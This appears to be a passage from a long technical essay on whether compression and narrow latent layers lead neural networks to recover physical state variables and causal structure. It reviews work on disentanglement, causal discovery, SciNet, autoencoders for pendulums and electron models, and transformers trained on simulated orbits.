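As with the two forces on the sledge, the sum and difference determine both original quantities, so the new pair has the same dimension and carries the same information. Infinitely many nonlinear recodings, such as θ and ω + θ³, work equally well. A minimal sufficient statistic determines which pasts to merge, but not which numbers should represent the merged groups.

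One recoding is a particular problem for the compression argument because it is minimal but does not require the network to compute a velocity. For a metre-long pendulum swinging back and forth, the angle now and the angle a tenth of a second ago determine the state, as the angle and velocity do. A network that receives these two angles could pass them unchanged through a two-variable bottleneck.

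The choice of code makes no difference to forecasting, but it matters to someone who wants to intervene. A light tap on the pendulum changes its angular velocity ω but not its angle θ. In the other code, the same tap raises u and lowers v. A researcher who increased only u, hoping to change one physical quantity, would change both the angle and the velocity.

### Disentangled codes

A latent state is disentangled when changing one underlying factor of the data changes only one latent variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled latent state from unlabelled observations alone.

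Their theorem shows that, for data x generated from two or more independent factors z, infinitely many invertible functions f mix the factors completely, so that changing any one factor changes every output of f, while f(z) keeps the same probability distribution as z. The data can therefore also be described with f(z) as the factors instead of z. Both descriptions assign the same probability to every observation, so a method that receives only x cannot distinguish them, even though a latent state that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z).

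For example, a scatter plot of two independent factors that each follow a standard bell curve is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, although each new axis mixes both factors. For factors with other distributions, one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

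Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods find disentangled codes in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods and ten latent variables. One method limits how much information the latent state can hold. Another starts with a tight limit and gradually relaxes it, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method and the strength of its constraint together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. The theorem doesn't depend on these percentages, which may not carry over to other settings because the images were toy-like and all the models shared one architecture.

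They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about the models, which lead it to particular solutions, and about the data, which make those solutions match the true factors. A classic example is independent component analysis, which can separate two voices recorded by two microphones. It is guaranteed to work if the voices are independent, their signals do not follow bell curves and the microphones mix them linearly. The guarantee no longer holds if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

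Locatello and colleagues point to three promising sources of extra information: interaction with the system, knowledge of which observations share a factor, and structure in time. For a pendulum, the experimenter could tap it, or supply pairs of recordings that begin at the same angle. Structure in time is harder to use, because the results they cite on nonlinear mixing and time concern sources that are independent of each other, whereas the angular velocity ω is the rate of change of the angle θ. An experimenter could instead require one latent variable to be readable from a single snapshot and the other to be its rate of change. Up to a relabelling of the angle, only θ and ω satisfy this. But the experimenter would then be supplying part of the physics instead of leaving the network to learn it through the bottleneck.

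### Cause and effect in two variables

Even when the variables are already meaningful, compression may not reveal which of them is the cause. Let x record whether a night is clear and y whether there is frost at dawn. Clear skies let the ground lose heat, so x causes y. Suppose half the nights in one winter are clear, and frost follows 80% of clear nights and 20% of cloudy ones. These three numbers specify p(x) and p(y|x). The product p(x)p(y|x) gives the probability of each combination, so a clear night with frost has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

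The reverse description, p(y)p(x|y), also needs three numbers: how often frost occurs, how often the night before a frosty dawn was clear, and how often the night before a frost-free dawn was clear. Here they are again 50%, 80% and 20%. The two descriptions give identical probabilities and have the same length, so they fit any record of that winter equally well and compression favours neither. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit tie in the same way.

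If the next winter is cloudier, with only 20% of nights clear, but the physics of frost stays the same, one number changes in the causal description and all three change in the reverse description. Frost becomes less common (32% of nights), the share of frosty dawns that follow clear nights falls from 80% to 50%, and the share of frost-free dawns that follow clear nights falls from 20% to about 6%.

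Over ten such winters, the causal description needs ten values of p(x) and two shared numbers for p(y|x), or 12 in total. The reverse description needs 30, as many as describing each winter separately. The advantage depends on what varies:

| What differs between the ten datasets | Numbers needed for p(x)p(y\|x) | Numbers needed for p(y)p(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Only p(x) | 12 | 30 |
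| Only p(y\|x) | 21 | 30 |
| Both p(x) and p(y\|x), independently | 30 | 30 |
| Only p(y), with p(x\|y) fixed | 30 | 12 |

The last row could arise even though clear skies still cause frost. Suppose ten archives hold records of nights from the same winter, but each archivist kept a different proportion of the frosty nights. The share of frosty nights that were clear is the same in every archive, and only the frequency of frost differs. The shortest description runs from effect (frost) to cause (clear skies), because the variation comes from how the archivists selected the records.

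The 12-number description is also not unique. One could instead store the frequency of frost in each winter and the two shared numbers, then work out how many nights were clear. This alternative still contains the rule p(y|x), so repeated conditions favour the stable rule more firmly than they favour any particular way of describing each winter.

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves the general result behind this example. If x causes y and either p(x) or p(y|x) changes, then both p(y) and p(x|y) change, barring exact cancellations. So if only one causal mechanism changes between environments, the causal direction is the one in which only one of the two distributions changes. If both mechanisms change, the comparison does not reveal the direction.

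With many variables, they recommend comparing environments in pairs. Any two winters may differ in only one mechanism, but over ten winters every mechanism may have changed at least once, so pooling all the data can hide the stable rules. For each candidate graph, their method counts the conditional distributions that change, summed over all pairs. The true causal graph never has a higher count than another candidate and, given enough environments with few changes each, very probably has a lower count than all the others.

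### From counting parameters to counting bits

Counting parameters is crude, since a parameter can be stored precisely or roughly. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, count bits instead. They start from the Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so they work with a restricted class of programs and minimise a total of the form

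L(model) − Σ log₂ p(xᵢ).

L(model) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the sum gives the number needed to encode the data once the model is known. A standard prediction loss measures only the second part. They illustrate the difference with two programs that give identical outputs in two contexts. One program stores a rule once and reuses it, while the other computes everything with a single, more elaborate network. Both have the same prediction loss, so minimising it does not guarantee that a model contains a reusable rule.

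Their main result concerns how much reusing distributions across environments shortens a description. Suppose ten environments each need a distribution from a list of 18. Choosing separately for each environment takes 10 × log₂ 18, or about 42 bits. If only two distinct distributions occur, naming those two and recording which environment uses which takes about 18 bits by their formula. With seven distinct distributions, this method no longer saves any bits. They also prove that storing separate mechanisms can take far less space than storing one table of all combinations. Neither proof directly compares the causal factorisation with its reverse, so the proofs alone do not show that the shortest description points from cause to effect.

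One of their experiments comes closer to that comparison. They generated five environments from the rule y = ax + noise, with ten samples each. In the causal direction, eight distinct parameter values describe all five environments. A reverse model can fit each environment equally well but needs eleven. With so few samples, the shortest total description used fewer values than the true model, because encoding the extra values would have taken more bits than their added accuracy saved. In a separate test that assumed the causal direction, adding data led the method to use more mechanisms.

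Liang and colleagues achieve this rigour partly by weakening the meaning of "cause". On their definition, X algorithmically causes Y if the selected program includes a step that computes the probabilities of Y from X and no step in the opposite direction. This property of the program need not match what would happen if somebody changed X in the world, because Liang and colleagues assume no knowledge of which mechanisms differ between environments, or how. Perry and colleagues also don't need to know which mechanisms changed, but they assume that each variable keeps the same direct causes in every environment.

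The result also depends on the coding scheme. A scheme that writes every distribution as a full table gives all models the same length, so it favours none of them. The saving in model length is also fixed, while the bits needed to encode the data grow with the amount of data. Liang and colleagues accept that with unlimited data their criterion reduces to goodness of fit, which again leaves the causal direction undetermined.

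They nevertheless suggest that a language model trained on much of the internet "may have no choice but to learn (algorithmic) causality" if current scaling trends continue. They leave open whether such models store and reuse mechanisms in this way. I think "no choice" is too strong, since ordinary training does not penalise a network for storing a rule twice if it has room. Even if they are right, a model organised this way could still make wrong predictions about interventions.

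### Adding causes to the bottleneck

A more direct approach is to put causation into the objective. The ordinary information bottleneck rewards a code Z for the information it holds about a target Y. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace this with a measure of causal control and minimise

I(X;Z) − βI_c(Y | do(Z)).

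The new term, I_c, measures how much setting Z by intervention reduces uncertainty about Y on average. Since Z is only a summary of the input, setting it means choosing one of the inputs it summarises and imposing that input.

Their mouse-gene simulation shows why this matters. A gene has four positions that may carry mutations, and the target is the mouse's body mass. A mutation at position 1 or 2 alone adds one unit. Mutations at both add four units, or three if position 3 is also mutated. Position 4 has no effect. Mice from wild strains are lighter for other reasons and more often carry mutations at positions 3 and 4. Strain is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes mutations at position 4 correlate with body mass even though they don't affect it.

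The ideal causal code has four values, one for each possible genetic contribution (zero, one, three or four units). With the weight placed entirely on causal control, the Causal Information Bottleneck found this code in 95% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck, also limited to four values, merged the cases with and without the protective mutation and gave different codes to some mice that differed only at position 4. This makes sense for prediction because, at the simulation's settings, about 84% of mice with mutations at both positions 3 and 4 are wild, so these mutations help to predict a low body mass. But that correlation would be a poor guide to changing a mouse's mass by editing position 4.

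The causal version avoids this mistake because it also receives the effects of interventions, or enough causal knowledge to calculate them from observations. In these experiments, Simoes and colleagues specified that adjusting for strain removes the confounding, so the algorithm did not have to infer this from the gene and body-mass data. When they removed confounding from a simpler example, where the target depended on whether a number was odd or even, the ordinary bottleneck also found the causal code.

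### Data from many conditions

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that scientific data usually span more than a single winter at one site. Decades of weather records cover deserts, oceans, summers and storms, and air obeys the same equations in all of them. Storing one rule and applying it everywhere should take much less space than storing a separate pattern for each place. Liang and colleagues give the example of an apple falling in Europe and an iron ball falling in Asia. A compressor can store the acceleration due to gravity once and add a second value only if the small difference between places justifies the extra bits.

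This is a strong reply, and it may well be right for the local physics of air. Forecasting also partly settles the direction of causation, because the inputs come before the outputs. But the order of events does not remove confounding. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one. If the network never receives the air pressure itself, the barometer reading remains an excellent predictor, so a compressed model should keep it. Similarly, a compressed network given mutations and body masses but no strains should keep position 4.

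More records help only if some mechanisms stay fixed while others change, and the changes are separate enough that one stable rule takes less information to encode than several local ones. Compression cannot isolate a factor that stays constant throughout the data. For example, the sideways deflection of wind depends on latitude and on how fast the planet rotates. All weather records from Earth share essentially the same rotation rate, and another century of them would too, so a network can store the deflection as a function of latitude without representing rotation as a separate cause.

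The network must also be able to tell conditions apart, either from labels or from the inputs themselves. Perry and colleagues assume that each dataset comes from a known environment, and that any hidden common cause stays fixed within it. Ordinary training data often mix environments without labels, and people may have selected the records by outcome, as in the frost archives. The causal methods above also start from named variables, such as frost or a mutation, whereas a network may have to build its variables from raw measurements. If it represents a pendulum by u and v, a tap that changes one physical quantity changes both latent variables, so the sparse changes that should reveal the mechanism no longer look sparse.

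## Experiments with narrow layers on systems with known physics

If a constraint forces a network to find the physical variables, the network should find them when the constraint is tightened and lose them when it is loosened. Pendulums and small quantum systems allow a fairly direct test, because the experimenter knows how many variables the system has and can choose the latent layer's width, the number of latent variables in it. But few experiments change only the width, so the designers' other constraints matter too.

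### SciNet's pendulum, planets and qubits

Iten and colleagues trained SciNet on 95,000 examples of simulated damped pendulums. The encoder compressed 50 positions from the first five seconds of motion into three latent variables, and the decoder used these to predict the position at any chosen moment in the first ten seconds. The typical error was below 2% of the starting amplitude. One latent variable varied almost linearly with the pendulum's stiffness, another varied almost linearly with its damping factor, and the third went unused.

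This result depends on the data, in which only stiffness and damping varied between pendulums. Every pendulum had the same mass, starting amplitude and phase. If the amplitude and phase had varied too, the decoder would have needed four numbers, and a layer of three would have been too narrow. The two numbers that SciNet stored are constants describing each pendulum, not state variables such as its current angle.

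The layer had room for the third variable, so width also doesn't explain why it went unused. SciNet's training adds noise to the latent variables and penalises departures from a standard bell curve. This discourages unnecessary variables and favours independent ones. Iten and colleagues say the textbook variables appeared under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling, and they leave correlated data to future work. If stiffer pendulums had also tended to have heavier damping, the same penalty could have favoured a variable that mixed stiffness and damping.

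In the collision experiment by Iten and colleagues, the layer's width seems to matter more. A free particle hits a particle that rotates on a rod, and SciNet must predict where the rotating particle goes next. The layer had one variable, and they set the weight of the independence penalty to zero. The question already included the free particle's path after the collision, so the only other quantity the decoder needed was the total angular momentum. SciNet stored this quantity, much as the ideal encoder for the sledge stores the sum of the two forces.

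The planetary experiment is the most striking of the set, but its latent layer is as wide as its input. SciNet received two angles, the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth, and had two latent variables. The data were weekly observations over Copernicus' lifetime, simulated with circular orbits. SciNet predicted both angles up to 50 weeks ahead with an error below 0.4% of a full circle. Its latent variables were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

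The encoder took in two numbers and produced two, so it did not need to discard anything. The effective constraint was that Iten and colleagues allowed the network only to add a fixed amount to each latent variable every week. On circular orbits, the angles seen from the Sun grow at a constant rate, whereas Mars as seen from Earth sometimes slows down and moves backwards. The rule therefore suits a Sun-centred description but not an Earth-centred one. It suits sums and differences of the Sun-centred angles equally well, which is presumably why SciNet stored mixtures of the angles. Iten and colleagues accept that many systems have no description with such a simple rule, and suggest trying progressively more complex rules for those.

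Iten and colleagues varied the width of the narrow layer only in their quantum experiments. A pure state of one qubit, the simplest quantum system, takes two real numbers to describe, and a pure state of two qubits takes six. SciNet received the probabilities of 10 or 30 reference measurements and had to predict the outcome of another measurement. As the layer widened, the error fell, and it stopped falling at two variables for one qubit and six for two. When the reference measurements were not enough to determine the state, the error stayed high at every width.

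For the single qubit, the error fell slightly again at three variables. Iten and colleagues attribute this to an angle in the qubit's description that needs a second number, like the angle of a pendulum that swings over the top. They say this also makes the learned variables hard to interpret. The experiment therefore recovers the number of variables quite convincingly, but not a familiar set of them.

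### A threshold in a model of electrons

Frohnert, Koridon and Polla (2025), in *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States*, ran a larger test of the same kind on the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between L neighbouring sites and repel each other when two occupy the same site. Each site has its own potential, which makes it more or less attractive to electrons. They drew 100,000 random sets of potentials for each system size and calculated the lowest-energy state exactly for each set.

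Frohnert and colleagues gave their autoencoder three measurable quantities per site: the average number of electrons, how often two electrons share the site, and a measure of hopping to the next site. For six sites this gives 18 numbers. The input did not include the potentials. The researchers varied the latent layer from L − 3 to L + 2 variables, for even values of L from 4 to 14. In every case the reconstruction error dropped sharply at L − 1 variables and then levelled off.

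The threshold is L − 1 because raising all L potentials by the same amount adds a constant to the energy and leaves the state unchanged, so only the differences between sites matter. For six sites, the autoencoder needed five numbers to reproduce 18. This is good evidence that a sweep over widths can reveal a redundancy that counting the potentials would miss.

The training included four additional terms, which kept the latent states within a ball, pushed different states apart, and made the encoder and decoder smooth. Frohnert and colleagues removed different combinations of these terms for six sites and five latent variables. All the nonlinear versions reconstructed the data about equally well, while a linear autoencoder's error was about a hundred times larger. This suggests that the threshold comes from the data, not the additional terms, although the comparison covered only one width.

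In the latent space, states with strong potentials lay near the edge of the ball and states with weak ones near its centre, but Frohnert and colleagues found that neither the potentials nor the electron densities alone accounted for the arrangement. The ball shape came largely from the terms that confined and spread out the latent states. In two systems with an odd number of sites, the latent states formed a ring instead, because those systems have two states of equal lowest energy when there is no potential. The error still dropped at L − 1, but remained higher than in comparable systems.

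### Counting variables in video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) started from raw video, so nobody had chosen in advance which quantities to measure. Their nine systems were circular motion, a single pendulum, a rigid double pendulum, an elastic double pendulum, a swinging stick, a spiral wave like those in chemical reactions, a lava lamp, an inflatable "air dancer" and a flame. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers. The network received two successive frames, enough to show velocity as well as position, and predicted the next two.

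Chen and colleagues report that when the latent layer is shrunk, predictions fail long before its width reaches the true number of variables, so the point of failure cannot be used to find that number. They instead trained an autoencoder with a much wider latent layer and estimated how many dimensions its latent states actually occupied. They then trained a second autoencoder to compress those states through a layer of exactly that width. The combined network could still predict recognisable and reasonably accurate frames.

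This result counts against the claim that a narrow layer forces a network to find the state variables. The second stage shows that a layer of the right width could carry the necessary information. But when the layer was that narrow from the start, training failed to find a suitable code, even though the constraint ruled out many poor solutions.

The dimension estimate relies on how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a surface the number roughly quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ. The estimator infers d at each latent state from the distances to its nearest neighbours, then averages over all the states. The result is usually not a whole number, so Chen and colleagues rounded it to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions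 and velocities come in pairs.

That rounding builds some physics into the result. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues, 2024) lists the unrounded estimates for five of the systems. The table below shows these estimates, the results of ordinary rounding, and the number of active variables Chavelli and colleagues found with a different method, which used a layer ten variables wide.

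| System | True number | Estimate | Nearest even number | Nearest whole number | Active variables in a ten-wide layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral wave | 2 | 2.16 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Swinging stick | 4 | 4.89 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Without the assumption about pairs, the method would have given five for all three of the more complicated systems, which is close but wrong in each case. The flame, the lava lamp and the air dancer have no known answer to compare with, and Chen and colleagues claim only that the ranking of the estimates looks reasonable.

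### What the learned variables mean

Chen and colleagues tested whether their variables had physical meaning by training a small five-layer network to predict familiar quantities from them. For the single pendulum, the typical error was about 6 degrees for the angle and 43 degrees per second for the angular velocity. For comparison, they compressed the 8,192-number latent states of a wide network to two numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The errors were about 20 degrees and 135 degrees per second. The narrow layer had therefore kept much more of the relevant information than a linear summary of the same size. But recovering the angle and velocity took a nonlinear network and labelled examples, so the variables contained this information in an unfamiliar form.

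Chavelli and colleagues plotted the same kind of variables over time and found them hard to interpret. The single pendulum's two variables looked entangled or redundant. Two of the double pendulum's four variables followed the horizontal positions of its arms, and the other two were correlated with one of these. Only one of the elastic pendulum's six variables had a clear physical counterpart.

Chavelli and colleagues then added physical constraints one at a time. They first arranged the latent variables in pairs, making the second in each pair the rate of change of the first. This separated positions from velocities, but the variables still jumped, and those for the elastic pendulum remained largely uninterpretable. Next they widened the layer to ten variables and added a bell-curve penalty like SciNet's. The variables became smoother, and those for the elastic pendulum roughly followed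 the positions of the arms and the changing length of one of them. Adding a term that required energy conservation made a smaller difference.

Instead of the textbook angle, even the improved variable for the single pendulum resembled cos 2θ, which has the same value when the pendulum points straight down as when it points straight up. The comparisons also rest on plots of individual trajectories, so they suggest a match but don't measure how close it is.

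The ten-wide layer gave the right number of active variables for all five systems, without any rounding. However, Chavelli and colleagues chose a different balance between reconstruction and penalty for each system. The weight on reconstruction ranged from 7 to 80 and was generally higher for systems with more variables. A higher weight favours keeping more variables active. Since the correct counts were known in advance, this is weaker evidence than if a single setting had worked for every system.

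### Layers wider than necessary

The clearest evidence that width is not the cause comes from Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*. They used Chen and colleagues' 1,200 one-second videos of a real pendulum, reduced to 28 × 28 grey pixels. Their network never reconstructs a frame. One encoder compresses a short window of past frames X into a latent state Z_X and a window of future frames Y into Z_Y, and training minimises

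I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) − βI(Z_X;Z_Y).

This method extends the ordinary information bottleneck by compressing the target as well as the input. With β set to 100, prediction outweighs compression, and Martini and colleagues treat the layer's width as the main constraint.

The researchers also built some physical assumptions into the model. The same encoder handles past and future, so both latent states use the same variables. The researchers expected physical states to change little in a sixtieth of a second, so a second network predicts the future latent state by adding a change to the past one.

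Martini and colleagues varied the layer's width and the number of frames in each window. The information shared by past and future rose until the layer had two variables, and did not rise noticeably after that. Probes for the angle and angular velocity also improved sharply when the layer reached two variables. With one frame per window, the probes recovered the angle well but the velocity badly. Adding a second frame fixed the velocity estimate. The method therefore indicated that the pendulum has two state variables and that one of them is a rate of change.

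Plotted against each other, the two latent variables formed a ring in which the direction from the centre corresponded to the pendulum's angle and the distance from the centre to its angular velocity. States of equal total energy lay along the paths the pendulum traced, as they should when there is little friction. Martini and colleagues describe this agreement as unexpected, because their objective doesn't require any particular arrangement. They explain that the penalty terms pull the latent states towards a round, bell-shaped cloud. A ring is a natural way to flatten a repeating angle and a velocity into such a cloud, so the penalty probably accounts for some of the resemblance.

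They then widened the layer to eight variables. Two estimators of dimension, including the one that Chen and colleagues used, still gave a value of about two. The wider layer also made training much more reliable. With two latent variables, a small probe's error for the angle averaged 13.5 degrees over ten runs, although the best run achieved 0.28. With eight, the average was 0.23 degrees and the runs hardly differed. As in Chen and colleagues' first attempt, the narrow layer made a good solution harder to find, even though its width was "correct". The main results for the two-variable layer come from the best of ten runs, selected by how much information the past and future latent states shared, and a typical run was considerably worse.

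But the eight variables in the wide layer could hardly have occupied more than two dimensions. In a clean video of one rigid arm, the angle determines every pixel apart from camera noise. Two successive frames can therefore vary in only two independent ways, and a smooth encoder cannot turn a two-dimensional set of inputs into a higher-dimensional set of latent states. The need to predict kept the variables from occupying fewer than two dimensions.

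A more demanding test would add something irrelevant to the video. The objective should discard random flicker, since past flicker doesn't help predict the future. It should retain the motion of a second pendulum in the background, because that motion is predictable too. The network would then need four variables, and the objective would not identify which two describe the pendulum of interest. Martini and colleagues list strong noise, chaotic motion and systems with unknown variables as the tests that should come next.

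In *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also start with more latent variables than they expect to need. Their network, SPS-GAN, generates trajectories or videos, and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. SPS-GAN's latent variables come in pairs of a position q and a momentum p. Hamilton's equations derive their motion from an energy function H(q, p), and extra terms account for friction and outside forces.

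To remove unnecessary position-momentum pairs, Yang and colleagues penalise the sum of |∂H/∂q| over all positions. When the energy H does not depend on a position, that derivative is zero, and in a system without friction or outside forces the corresponding momentum stays constant. The penalty therefore encourages the network to leave unneeded pairs inactive. Yang and colleagues report that the number of active dimensions matched the expected degrees of freedom in the systems they examined, including conservative, damped and driven ones. The layer's width did not impose that number, but they had strongly constrained the network in another way, by supplying the general form of the equations of motion and a penalty on redundant coordinates.

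### What a narrow layer contributes

Narrow layers still have advantages, particularly when a network's output becomes its next input. When Chen and colleagues ran their double-pendulum networks this way for many steps, those with 64 or 8,192 latent variables soon produced blurred pictures or an empty background. Passing each prediction through the narrow layer kept the pendulum recognisable for much longer, even when the researchers covered part of the first frames or added noise to them. A small error in a wide layer can produce a latent state that corresponds to no real pendulum, and a narrow layer has fewer directions in which such errors can occur.

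Despite this stability, predictions one step ahead were less accurate through the narrow layer than through the wide one. Chen and colleagues balanced stability and accuracy better by using the wide layer for several steps and the narrow one for the next. Their results also show that average pixel error is a poor measure of physical accuracy, because an empty background can score better than a sharp picture of a pendulum in slightly the wrong place.

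The Hubbard experiment showed a similar advantage. After training, Frohnert and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and searched the latent space for the lowest-energy state under a new set of potentials. The search was most accurate with L − 1 latent variables and became less accurate with more, although reconstruction remained good. In wider layers, the search could move in directions that the training data had barely constrained and reach outputs that no physical state would produce. With 14 sites and the widest layer, every search left the permitted region. Extra width may therefore be harmful when another procedure chooses the latent state, even if it is harmless for encoding real states.

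In other designs, width also affects the form of the variables. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks on simulated particles. Each particle receives a list of numbers, called a message, from each of its neighbours, and the network uses the sum of these messages to predict the particle's acceleration. Some constraints, such as limiting each message to as many numbers as the space has dimensions, made the messages match the true forces far better.

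Suppose every particle has unit mass, and let g be the function that turns the summed messages into an acceleration. If one neighbour sends message m₁ and exerts force F₁, accurate prediction requires g(m₁) = F₁. With a second neighbour, it requires g(m₁ + m₂) = F₁ + F₂ = g(m₁) + g(m₂), so g must be linear if it is smooth. If messages also have as many components as forces, and the forces can point in any direction, g is invertible and each message must be a linear mixture of the force components. If messages have more components than forces, g can ignore some combinations of those components, and the ignored combinations can contain anything. The narrow message has this effect only in combination with summing the messages, which builds in the physical rule that forces from different neighbours add.

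Flowing air is a harder case because researchers seldom know the right bottleneck width in advance. In *Decoder Decomposition for the Analysis of the Latent Space of Nonlinear Autoencoders With Wind-Tunnel Experimental Data* (2024), Mo, Traverso and Magri studied autoencoders trained on data from the wake behind an obstacle and found that a poorly chosen width can produce latent variables that duplicate each other. Counting the variables in such a layer would overestimate the number of independent patterns in the flow.

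### Why the number is easier to recover than the form

Across these experiments, networks often recover the number of variables, whether the narrow layer has exactly that many units or more. This is expected because recoding a state, for example by replacing two variables with their sum and difference, does not change its dimension. Any training method that keeps the predictive information and discards the rest should give the same count, whether it relies on a narrow layer, a penalty or clean data.

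The form of the variables depends on the encoding, and in most of these experiments an additional constraint helps to explain that form. SciNet's planetary angles depended on a rule that the variables change at a constant rate. Its separation of stiffness from damping depended on sampling the two independently and on a penalty that favours independent variables. Chavelli and colleagues obtained separate positions and velocities by requiring one to be the rate of change of the other. The main exception is the collision experiment, which had only one variable and so no others to mix it with.

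These constraints are legitimate, and physicists use similar ones when they choose convenient variables. But each experimenter could check the result against a known answer. Martini and colleagues point out that their probes can't be used on a system whose correct variables are unknown, and suggest testing forecasts outside the training conditions instead. For Chen and colleagues' flame, the method gives a count of variables and a set of latent values, but a physicist would still have to work out what the values represent.

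## Sequence models trained on simulated motion

Most of the networks in those experiments had a narrow layer between input and output. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, usually has none. It represents each entry in a sequence by a list of numbers, often several hundred, and can use every earlier entry to predict the next one. Researchers can still limit how many earlier entries it receives. Planetary orbits are a good test of this limit's effect because Newton's and Kepler's descriptions use the same number of variables.

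### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues call their test of whether structure carries over to new tasks an inductive bias probe. For orbits, it has five steps.

1. Choose the state that matters according to the theory. For a planet and its star this is six numbers: the two masses, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star in the plane of the orbit.
2. Build 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Within a dataset, the answer is always the same weighted sum of the six numbers. The weights differ between datasets.
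3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new inputs, so that every input receives 100 answers.
5. For each pair of inputs x and x′, calculate how closely the answers agree.

The measure of agreement is

I(x, x′) = −mean of [m(x) − m(x′)]²,

where m(x) is one copy's answer to x and the mean runs over the 100 copies. It is zero if every copy gives both inputs the same answer, and negative otherwise.

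Vafa and colleagues compare the copies with an oracle, a simple model that receives the six numbers directly and learns from the same datasets. They do not score the copies for accuracy, because a hundred examples do not determine the answer to a new input. Suppose two sequences end with a planet in almost the same state, but one contains weekly observations and the other six-monthly ones. The oracle gives them nearly equal answers whatever the weights, and a network that generalises from the Newtonian state should do the same. If the network matches the oracle in this way for all pairs, a plot of its agreement against the oracle's follows the diagonal.

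The researcher must specify the theory in advance, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A network organised around ellipses could hold the same information and still score badly, because a weighted sum of position and velocity is a complicated function of an ellipse's size and elongation. A poor score is therefore evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's description, but it doesn't rule out other compact descriptions.

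### A good predictor without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences. Each sequence contained 1,000 observations of a star and up to ten planets. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the researchers divided each axis into 7,000 cells. The network predicted the next cell much as a language model predicts the next word.

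The network's forecasts were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here, since the reported errors imply that guessing "the planet has not moved" would score about 0.998. But one step ahead, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

The same network did poorly on the inductive bias probe. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

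Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force poorly at the others. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for other systems. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 test points, calling each sample a galaxy. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them.

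| Source of the force values | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not include distance. The one for galaxy 2 is practically a constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which makes 2.19m₁ close to zero. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was given forces from an oracle that received the true states, so the task was feasible.

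The table is strong evidence that the fine-tuned network's function was not Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go slightly further and conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same network, which computes a single function, and only the test points changed. When no short formula fits that function well, the search can easily return a different bad one each time, so the five formulas do not show that the network contained five laws.

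The failure also occurred without the large difference in mass between stars and planets. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with comparable masses and fine-tuned it on points from the trajectories they tested it on. The search then returned m₁/exp(r), which correctly falls with distance but has the wrong mathematical form and omits one of the masses.

They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello and in a lattice problem, where a walker moves along a line of up to five positions. Almost all the moves that the Othello transformer rated most likely were legal. They then fine-tuned it on small datasets based on the board position and compared it with a transformer that started from random weights. The Othello transformer was no better at giving the same answer to move sequences that lead to the same board (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect),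 and it was worse at giving different answers to different boards (0.62 against 0.84). On the lattice, the networks did well with few positions and worse as the number grew.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. Even when a fine-tuned network reconstructed a board wrongly, the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the true one. This fits the theory of minimal sufficient statistics, since boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable when the network only has to predict a legal next move. The full board matters for later moves, but a transformer receives the whole game so far at every move and can recompute what it needs, so its latent state does not have to carry everything that determines the future.

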